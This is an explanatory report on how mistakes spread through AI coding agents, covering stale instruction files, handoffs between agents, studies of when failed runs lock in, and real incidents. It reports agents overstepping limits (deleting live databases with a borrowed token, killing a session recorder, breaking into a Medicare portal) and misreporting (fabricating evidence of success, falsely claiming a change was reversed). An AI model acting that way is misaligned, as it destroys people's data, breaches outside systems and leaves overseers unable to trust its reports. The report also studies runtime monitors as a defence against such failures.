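Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the file as instructions, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that agents don't follow commands planted in malicious web pages. As a result, the model also ranks a stale description of the code in the file above the code itself.

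They then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and no agent rewrote working code. However, the documentation was the outdated source in every project. If a team is halfway through replacing an old convention, the documentation may be right and most of the code out of date, and agents following the same instruction would keep spreading the old convention. Reporting the conflict is useful in both situations because a person can then correct whichever source is wrong.

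Stale lines can also mislead an agent without any sign in its output. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), Claude Code ran an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and followed an outdated procedure in 55 of 80. A third kind of outdated line misled it in none of 84 runs. In the 133 runs where the agent followed outdated lines, it mentioned the instruction file beforehand only twice, so someone reading the log would have had little evidence linking the mistake to the file. With the lines corrected, the agent made none of these mistakes.

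Some agents also save memories, which are records of past runs or lessons drawn from them, and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how one bad record can lead to more. The agent retrieves it as an example, performs the new task badly as a result, and stores that run as another example.

Deleting the first bad record may not end the cycle, because a faulty lesson can shape new runs, from which the agent then derives the same lesson again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this loop "error reproduction". Its remedy is to store only what happened and how it turned out, and to have the model work out fresh guidance for each task. This did better on new tasks than the other memory designs the researchers tested. Bad runs remain in the store, though, so they can still influence later guidance indirectly.

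### Handoffs between agents

An agent that delegates part of a job sends another agent a description of the task and gets back a result. The receiving agent often sees neither the files nor the reasoning behind the description, so it has less information than the sender had for checking the description's claims.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. It reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central coordinator reduces this to 4.4 times.

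Those figures are "trace-level" estimates, which the researchers derive from the text of the runs and define as the extra work that coordination failures cause. They don't mean that such teams fail 17 or 4 times as often. For whole tasks, the researchers put the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. The paper's average success rates are 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for teams with a coordinator, which give failure ratios of 1.18 and 1.01. The trace-level figure also didn't predict success once the researchers took other features of the teams into account. And the 17.2 can't describe a mistake spreading from one agent to the next, because the independent agents never communicate and a program joins their answers.

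On coding tasks, the differences were modest. Single agents solved 52.2% of a set of real GitHub issues, and the four kinds of team solved between 44.4% and 51.1%. On terminal tasks, single agents solved 34.4%, independent teams 35.0% and coordinated teams 27.8%. Each combination covered only 20 tasks, and the agents in each team shared a computing budget equal to that of one agent.

Researchers can measure the spread more directly by planting errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions through six team designs, with and without a planted factual error. An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same kind of error in the input shared by all the agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. This is probably because teammates with the correct version can outvote or correct one misinformed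 agent, but when the error is shared, no agent has the correct version. The tasks were encyclopedia questions and the models were all from the Qwen family, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to coding.

Repetition adds to the effect. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the instructions of the first agent and watched it move through the team. Where agents worked in a chain, it advanced one agent at a time. In their model, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim when several colleagues repeat it. If each of *m* colleagues has an independent chance *q* of passing the claim on, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

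1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If each colleague has a 20% chance (*q*) of getting the agent to accept the claim, three colleagues have a 49% chance. Three colleagues who all got the claim from the same source provide no more evidence than one, but the receiving agent may not have that information.

The sender's report of finished work also affects whether the receiver completes the task. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then let a model continue from there. They varied whether the history recorded the change as successful and whether the database actually contained it. A false report of success cut the completion rate from 45% to 28% when the change was missing, while a true report raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was present. A handoff is therefore safer if the receiver checks the database or files itself before relying on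 the sender's report.

### One wrong schema, five carriers

An invented case shows how the carriers work together. A company asks an agent to build a nightly job that emails an invoice to every paying subscriber. At step 3, the agent opens an old schema file, which describes the tables in the database, and concludes that a column called "active" marks paying subscribers. But the company moved that information to a column called "status" a year ago. The old column is still there, but nothing updates it, so it also marks people who have since canceled.

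At step 5, the model writes a plan to fetch the subscribers, build the invoices, write tests and schedule the job. The plan depends on an assumed meaning of "active" and includes no step to check it. By step 8, the context contains the old schema file, the model's conclusion and three queries that use the column. All three queries ran without an error, so nothing in the history indicates a mistake, and the model's next query follows the same pattern.

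At step 12 the agent writes a function meant to return all paying subscribers, and the mistake is now in the workspace. At step 15 it writes tests with made-up subscribers, setting "active" to true for the ones who are supposed to pay, so the tests pass. At step 30 it adds a line to AGENTS.md telling future agents to use "active" to find paying subscribers.

A week later, a different agent starts work on a revenue report. The harness loads AGENTS.md, and the agent passes the rule on to two helpers, one to write the report and one to review it. The reviewer approves the report because it follows the rule exactly.

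At step 4, one query comparing the two columns would have exposed the mistake. A week later, after a former customer complains, a developer has to correct the function, the test data, the report and the instruction file, AGENTS.md, and can't take back the invoices already sent. If the developer fixes only the function and its tests, the next agent to read the uncorrected line in AGENTS.md may change the function back.

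## When runs go wrong and why agents seldom recover

In the invoice example, the agent made its mistake at step 3, and the first sign of trouble was a customer's complaint a week later. Two studies from 2026 looked for this pattern in real runs. One identified when each failed run went wrong, when it could no longer recover, and when the trouble became visible. The other labeled individual steps as correct or incorrect and tracked what happened after the first mistake.

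### Three moments in a failed run

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent types commands in a disposable container and a test suite then checks the container's final state. The study was led from University College London and is separate from Zhao's hazard analysis. The researchers paired seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each of three harnesses and compared all 21 combinations on the same 89 tasks. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

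Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each failed run, and two people then read the whole run and decided the final labels. They marked the decisive error, which is the mistake, not necessarily the first, that in hindsight determined that the run would fail. They also marked lock-in, the step after which they saw no recovery, and the first visible sign that something was wrong. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

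The median recovery window was only one step, even though the median decisive error and the median lock-in were five steps apart. This is possible because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. Suppose three runs have their decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 20, and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 20. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the windows are 10, 1 and 0 steps, with a median of 1. In the real data, error and lock-in fell on the same step in 39% of failed runs, while 239 runs, a fifth of the total, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

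In one run the three moments were unusually far apart. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git records. At step 2 it ran a command to search for the repository's hidden .git folder and move to the folder that contained it. The command printed nothing, and the agent took the silence to mean that it was now inside the repository. It was still in the folder where it had started. (When a search like this finds nothing, the command it used resolves to the current folder, so the shell stays put and reports no error.)

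At step 6 the agent ran two git commands to set up a branch, again without any output, and began to build the site. The annotators placed lock-in at this step. Git normally prints a message when it creates a branch and an error when it can't, so the missing output was a reason to check. The agent then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder, and none of those steps produced an error. At step 23, 21 steps after the mistake and 17 after lock-in, it tried to stage the finished pages and git returned the error "not a git repository". One short command at step 3 to print the current folder's name would have exposed the problem.

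Lock-in describes what an agent did, which may differ from what it could still have done. Moving finished web pages to another folder is easy, so a good repair may have been possible even at step 23. The one-step median therefore measures how quickly agents commit to a mistake, and an outside check might have had longer than that to save the run.

### What the decisive errors were

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by what triggered them.

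| Trigger of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption (a false premise) | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject, tool or API | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a reasonable strategy but couldn't carry it out | 8.8% |
| Hit an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
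| Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed, or could have got it with a simple check, but failed to use it properly. This group covers false premises, neglected requirements, misread output, ignored evidence and premature action. It was the largest group for every combination of model and harness, accounting for 44% to 80% of failures. Missing knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8% of failed runs. The line between the two groups depends on hindsight, because annotators who already know how a run ended can spot clues more easily.

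A run by Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how an agent can keep relying on a false premise despite direct evidence against it. The task was to create a shared folder at /srv/shared, with a group of users and rules about who could open it. The agent first tried sudo, which runs a command with administrator rights, and the shell printed "sudo: not found". The message means that sudo isn't installed, but the agent concluded that it didn't have administrator rights.

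The agent next ran a command to create the folder without sudo and then, only if that worked, to create the group with sudo. The shell again returned an error because it could not find sudo. Only the second half of the command used sudo, so the first half had worked and /srv/shared now existed. But the agent wrote that it lacked permission to create the folder. It then tried a temporary directory, got the same error and drew the same conclusion.

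The agent finally built the shared folder inside its own home directory and set the access rules there. Its last check accurately showed both the rules and the location, root/srv/shared, but the agent used it to confirm the rules and overlooked the location. On Linux, /root is the administrator account's home directory, so the agent had had full rights from the start and never needed sudo.

### What agents do after lock-in

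Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. The table shows which activity took up most of the remaining steps in each run, and that activity's share of all the steps agents took after lock-in.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
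| Stopped or gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents in the group that used the most resources recognized that something was wrong, but they kept making plausible repairs aimed at the wrong cause. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that extra iterations seldom rescue such runs. GPT-5 solved 47.1% of tasks with a limit of 40 iterations and the same share with a limit of 150 or more, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved only from 38.0% to 41.7%.

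The table understates how common fabrication was because it counts only the main activity. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point used fake evidence to claim results or completion. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median starting point was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failure leads to fabrication, rather than the reverse. The timing supports this conclusion, though it may partly reflect how annotators recognize lock-in, since an agent that has started inventing results has usually stopped looking for real ones.

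In 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Those recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs from general agent benchmarks, between seven and eight per run. The agents later repaired 62% of these errors, excluding the one critical error in each run.

Successful and failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' data differed in how agents responded to warnings. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, at 74% and 72%. Agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Some of that gap is automatic, because runs in which the agent responds well tend to succeed.

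### After the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues worked forward from the first mistake instead of backward from the failure. They studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on Terminal-Bench, 565 on repairs to real software projects from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, and 102 on biological data analysis.

A step counted as a mistake only if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to something that changed the state of the work, so reading an irrelevant file didn't count. The decision had to be wrong on the evidence available at the time. It also had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task, although a later step could offset it. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The source data for the software and terminal runs came with labels for every step, which the researchers also checked and standardized.

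This definition is much stricter than the one Zhao and colleagues used. Only 23% of the solved terminal runs contained a mistake under it, compared with 71% in the London study of the same benchmark. Both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how an error was defined.

After a first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs. Its later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% of runs, according to two models used as judges. It carried on with new actions or declared the task finished in 72.6%. All three happened in 13.7%. When agents noticed a mistake, an error message had usually pointed to it. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

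These figures leave out the roughly 43% of failed runs in which the annotators found no single step where things went wrong. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up gradually, and a method that looks for the first bad step can't explain them.

The error rates given earlier, which rose about 14-fold after a wrong step in software work and 11-fold on terminal tasks, also come from the step labels. The judge models classified each mistake as either a root error, which is new, or a cascade error, which follows from an earlier one. Root errors fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. New mistakes didn't necessarily become rarer, because the total number of mistakes grew toward the end.

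Root errors and cascade errors also tend to be of different kinds. Faulty reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as commands that the shell rejects, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. If an agent wrongly assumes that a library is installed and then issues five commands that need it, a simple tally would count five bad commands and one bad assumption, but fixing the commands one at a time would leave the cause in place.

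In about 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the final step was labeled correct, so reading only the end of a log is a poor way to find out what happened. This figure isn't the share of failed runs with a known earlier error, because the study's definition would also count failed runs with no labeled mistake at any step.

### Why software agents recover more often

The 69.5% figure combines kinds of work with very different results. In software repair, agents failed to notice 76% of their first mistakes, yet solved the task in 72% of those runs. On terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The overall figure is closer to the terminal result because most runs with a mistake were on terminal tasks.

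Within each kind of work, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake. Terminal agents recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. Pooling the two groups would make noticing appear to reduce the chance of recovery, because agents noticed mistakes mostly on terminal tasks, where they rarely recovered either way.

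Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. A software project usually comes with tests that an agent can run as it works. If a change breaks something, a test may fail and show where, then pass once the agent has fixed it. The agent can therefore correct a mistake without understanding that it made one. Many terminal tasks lack such tests. An error message may show that one command failed, but it can't confirm that the next attempt is right, and a command can succeed in the wrong place, as in the shared-folder run.

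The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test different feedback on the same tasks, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. The London study also found visible error signals in 72% of failed terminal runs, so a lack of warning can't fully explain the failures. Agents may need feedback that identifies the cause of an error and shows whether the repair worked. That would explain why agents that noticed trouble so often repaired the wrong thing.

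Returning to an earlier state is another way to recover, but agents rarely try it unprompted. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. They took successful runs, steered the agent off course partway through, and checked whether it restored the state it had left. To catch hidden differences from the original state, they then replayed the rest of the original run to see if it still succeeded.

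Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had limited success at returning to the earlier state when left to continue on their own. Explicit instructions to do so raised the success rate by an average of about 18 percentage points across the agents tested, so the agents could backtrack more often than they did unprompted. The test measured backtracking, not recovery in general, because an agent that repaired the damage without going back would have failed.

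### Damage in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues also searched every run for unsafe actions, including the runs that had passed. They used a keyword scan to find candidates and had a model assess each one after reading the whole run. The main judge model flagged 65 actions, most commonly overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

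One agent ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build then worked, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Another agent killed the process recording its session, and that run also passed.

Such actions were rare. Even if each of the 65 had happened in a different run, they would have affected only 2.6% of runs. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. The audit is good evidence that a passing result can hide serious damage, but it can't reliably establish how often this happens.

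The step labels marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct. The annotators judged whether a step led the agent away from a solution, and deleting someone's experiment to free disk space can bring the agent closer to one. A monitor that checks only for mistakes that will lead to more mistakes could let such an action through.

### How firm the findings are

The two later studies are not independent. About 71% of the London study's runs came from the *CodeTracer* collection, and Rahman and colleagues also drew on it for their software and terminal runs. Where the studies agree, they may be describing some of the same runs. Li and colleagues had filtered the collection, removing runs that timed out and successful runs of fewer than ten steps.

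Most of those runs also used models from 2025. Pass rates in the London study ranged from 19% to 45%. Rahman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81.8% on the newer Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark versions differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress exactly, but current models may well fail at different points and for different reasons. The tasks were also self-contained benchmark exercises, with no colleague to answer a question or object to a bad plan.

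Decisive errors may come early only in terminal tasks. In the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their runs, the median first mistake came at step 7 in terminal tasks but at step 14 in software repair, where the median failed run lasted only 23 steps. Qi and colleagues found that critical errors often came in the middle or later part of a run. Their 86 software runs averaged about 120 steps, and the agents spent much of the early part exploring the project before making any important decisions.

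Even people find it difficult to identify the exact step where a run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had students locate the root cause in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. When two students labeled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

Annotators in the London study agreed far more closely about timing, scoring at least 0.94 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their runs were shorter, which may have made agreement easier, but both annotators also started from the same draft by Claude, which could have made their answers more alike. In the other study, where two people located the first mistake independently, agreement on the step was 0.73. We can be more confident in the broad pattern of late or missing recovery than in any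 exact step number.

### Finding the mistake afterwards

A developer who knows where a run went wrong can fix the cause instead of the symptoms. Rahman and colleagues built TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs with 44,341 labeled steps, to test whether models can find that point. A model reads a complete run and either names the first mistake or reports that there is none.

None of the six leading models tested found the exact step where the trouble began in as many as a third of the failed coding runs. The best results were 26.8% in software repair, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3% on terminal tasks, from GPT-5.5. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised the best scores to 48.7% and 54.2%, so the models could often roughly locate the mistake.

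They seemed better at deciding whether a run contained a mistake at all. The best F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are right with the share of real failures caught, were 69.9% in software repair and 88.2% on terminal tasks. These are only slightly higher than the scores of about 68% and 86% that a judge would get by calling every run a failure. Those baselines are high because about half of the software runs and three quarters of the terminal runs in the benchmark were failures.

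The researchers then trained a small model, Scout, to do the job. Scout has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading models have. It first learned from worked analyses of 1,904 labeled runs, then practiced on the same runs and was rewarded when its verdicts matched the labels.

The design of the reward mattered because most steps are correct. Suppose a failed run has 30 steps, of which 3 are wrong. A verifier that approves everything gets all 27 correct steps right and all 3 wrong steps wrong. Averaging its scores on the two kinds of step would give it 0.5 for finding nothing. The researchers multiplied the two scores instead:

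reward = 0.7 × (*R*₍correct₎ × *R*₍wrong₎) + 0.3 × *V*

Each *R* is the share of that kind of step that the verifier labels correctly, and *V* is 1 if it correctly judges whether the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. A verifier that approves every step now scores 0 on a failed run. The *V* term gives the verifier something to learn from before it can locate any mistakes. On a run with no mistakes, the product is replaced by 1 if the verifier approves every step and 0 otherwise.

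Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located the first mistake in a run more accurately than much larger models. Using it to choose among several finished attempts at each task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3% and 75.8%. Scout's gains were largest on terminal tasks, which also supplied most of its training runs. The method needs several complete attempts, so it can't prevent damage done during any of them.

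### Warning before lock-in

It is harder to tell that a run is beyond recovery while it is still going, because a live monitor can't see how it ends. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening portions of 600 runs, half of which had failed, and asked whether each was already beyond recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the runs that were beyond recovery when it had just the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements.

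The requirements helped most with mistakes that were hard to detect without them. Detection of neglected requirements rose from 3% to 22%, and detection of false premises rose from 15% to 32%. Obstacles in the environment were already visible in the agent's behavior, so their detection rose only from 38% to 42%.

The monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median warning time was zero steps. This may be partly because it was asked whether a run was already lost, a question that gives little reason to report a mistake the agent could still fix.

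Other evidence suggests that the early steps of a run often give little indication of whether it will succeed. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 147,002 coding runs from four collections, including many repeated attempts at the same tasks. They trained several kinds of predictor on the first 20,000 tokens of each run (a token is a word or part of one). The predictors had some success telling easy tasks from hard ones, but given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, they picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance. In the largest collection, only a third of the agents had edited any code by that point, so many of the decisive errors may not have happened yet.

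Monitors do somewhat better when they can check a run repeatedly. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read an agent's three latest actions and their results at step 5 and every three steps after that. On software repairs by GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, the monitor let 99% of the successful runs finish but stopped only 5% of the failing ones.

A stronger model caught more failing runs. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6, it stopped 32 of 99 failing runs, but also 14 of 326 that would have succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 read the same excerpts and stopped none of the failing runs.

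## Incidents in which a mistaken step did lasting damage

The benchmark runs took place in disposable containers, so a ruined system did no lasting damage. In everyday use, agents have made similar mistakes while they had access to customer databases, personal files and other organizations' websites. Most public accounts of these incidents come from one side, usually the person who lost the data.

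### One database for testing and live use

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He used Replit, a hosted platform where users describe an app and an agent writes it. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

When some database queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands instead of finding out why. The commands affected live data because Replit at the time gave each app a single database for both development and real customers, which Lemkin hadn't realized. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and according to SaaStr, Replit offered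 no way to enforce it.

A second error nearly made the loss permanent. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. If Lemkin had believed this, recoverable data would have stayed lost, but Vanlightly recounts that he tried the rollback anyway and got the data back. SaaStr calls the agent's claim a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have had no basis for an answer.

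Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reports that the company then separated development databases from live ones, improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. A delete command sent to that copy would fail no matter how the agent interpreted an empty query.

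### A token that could delete everything

On April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It looked for a credential that would allow the deletion, found an API token in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting company, Railway.

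When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the events, but a model can give a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real cause. The request itself, which both companies published, is firmer evidence.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could do anything else. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token was stored on the user's machine and was the broadest kind Railway issues, with access to the whole account.

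Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But the narrower tokens only restrict where actions can be taken, not which actions are allowed. If Crane needed to manage domains for live services, even a narrower token might have allowed the agent to delete the live volume.

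Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API (Railway, 2026).

Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when the data still seemed to be gone. PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. However, Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab reports that it recovered all the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*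 that Crane has confirmed the recovery. Accounts based only on Crane's original post therefore overstate the final loss of data, though not the disruption.

### Live data mistaken for disposable data

In three incidents from the second half of 2026, an agent set out to use or clear something temporary and erased the real thing.

In the first incident, a coding agent caused the live database of a personal website to be wiped. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems without asking. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with the code. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a shadow database, which it wipes and rebuilds from the project's migrations,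 the files that record each change to the structure. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped it.

The reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The migrations folder was out of date and had no record of two of the tables, so those disappeared altogether. A person skimming the command, "migrate diff", might have taken it for a harmless comparison. A few minutes later, the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done. Its report was accurate, unlike the Replit agent's, but the data was already gone. The developer restored part of it from backups and other sources.

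People made this kind of mistake before agents did. Prisma acknowledges that whenever older versions of its tool couldn't handle the state of a database, they suggested a command for starting from scratch. Developers, and later their agents, ran the command and deleted their data.

Also in July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while running in Codex. On most systems, the variable HOME holds the location of the user's home folder. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model tried to change HOME to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This could happen if, for example, the new value applied to only one command, and the command meant to delete the temporary folder ran after HOME had returned to its old value. Sottiaux found that the deletions were most common when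 users had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor automatic review of its actions. Codex's default sandbox would normally block such a deletion.

The largest of these deletions by number of files came in September. A developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent was repairing software that analyzes historical stock-options data, and most of the jobs went well. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to one job that involved rebuilding a test environment. A Windows junction looks like a folder but points to another folder. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so its deletion followed them into the developer's live files.

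The deletion ran at about 470 files a second, so the developer had little chance to interrupt it. It also damaged the project's git repository, leaving its history unrecoverable. Commenters on Reddit criticized the developer for keeping no remote copy. The developer has since deleted the post, which makes the story hard to check.

The git history was no help, and PocketOS couldn't use its ordinary backups, because in both cases the copy was stored where the command that destroyed the original could also destroy it.

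### An agent that broke into a government portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament and reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

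Although this was a research task rather than a coding task, it shows how a hosted agent's mistake can affect an organization that had no part in the work. The agent had permission to look for information about spending, but it mistakenly treated the institute's restriction as an obstacle and looked for another way to get non-public data.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. A backup would therefore not have helped. The harm was the unauthorized access itself and the work it created for the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12, during a review of past runs, but didn't email the agency until September 10, 83 days after the breach.

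### Where the agents ran and what was missing

The table groups the six cases by where the agent ran. "Missing boundary" means a control that would probably have stopped the damage despite the agent's mistake.

| Where the agent ran | Incident | Missing boundary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | Replit, July 2025 | Separate live database | Data recovered |
| Provider's internal systems | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Limits on what the agent could do to outside systems | Nothing deleted, but non-public data retrieved |
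| Developer's machine | PocketOS, April 2026 | Token without the power to delete live volumes | Data recovered after days of disruption |
| Users' machines | Codex home folders, July 2026 | Sandbox on file changes | Not reported |
| Developer's machine | Junctions, September 2026 | Sandbox on file changes, and a copy stored elsewhere | Git history lost |
| Not reported | Personal website, July 2026 | Database login without the right to erase tables | Data partly recovered |

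The PocketOS incident is hard to classify as local or hosted, because the agent found the token on a developer's machine but deleted data on Railway's servers. A sandbox that protected only local files would not have prevented the deletion, but one that hid the token or blocked requests to Railway could have.

In each of the five deletion cases, the agent made one or two false assumptions, such as that a volume belonged to staging or that a folder was temporary, and then took a single destructive action, without a long chain of errors. Even at PocketOS, where the agent took several steps to find the token, those steps worked as intended and led straight to the deletion. Limiting the destructive action itself is the most useful protection against this kind of damage, because there may be no chance to recover afterwards.

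### Longer chains in public bug reports

Less famous incidents provide better examples of errors that build on each other. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines GitHub issues posted by users. In one, an agent spent eight hours on a project, deleting 3,421 lines of working code and adding 555 lines that didn't work. The user put the damage at 23 days of development.

In another incident, a developer told an agent to add code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a settings file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then reported that it had reversed the change when it hadn't, so the error remained. In a separate mistake, it added a software library without checking that the library would run on that service, and the live system crashed.

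A third agent relied on an eight-day-old instruction file and concluded that a working login system was broken. It proposed deleting the code and rebuilding it, but never carried out the plan. The stale-instruction mistakes described earlier had the same cause.

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 AI coding projects, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, meaning unintended harm during ordinary use, leaving 789. Three people reviewed those and confirmed 547. Before dividing the remaining work, two of them labeled trial batches of 30 and 39 issues and agreed almost perfectly with the lead researcher (Cohen's kappa of 0.93 and 1.00).

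One incident could have several labels. These were the five most common:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got around an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of the project's state or earlier constraints | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claimed an action it had no evidence of taking | 86 | 15.7% |

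The researchers rated 326 incidents, about 60%, as high or critical in severity. They recorded data loss in 170 and financial loss in 48. Some of the harm built up slowly. One agent set up an expensive cloud database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later that it had cost $2,400 instead of about $30. A spending limit might have helped, but a block on destructive commands would not have, because the agent destroyed nothing.

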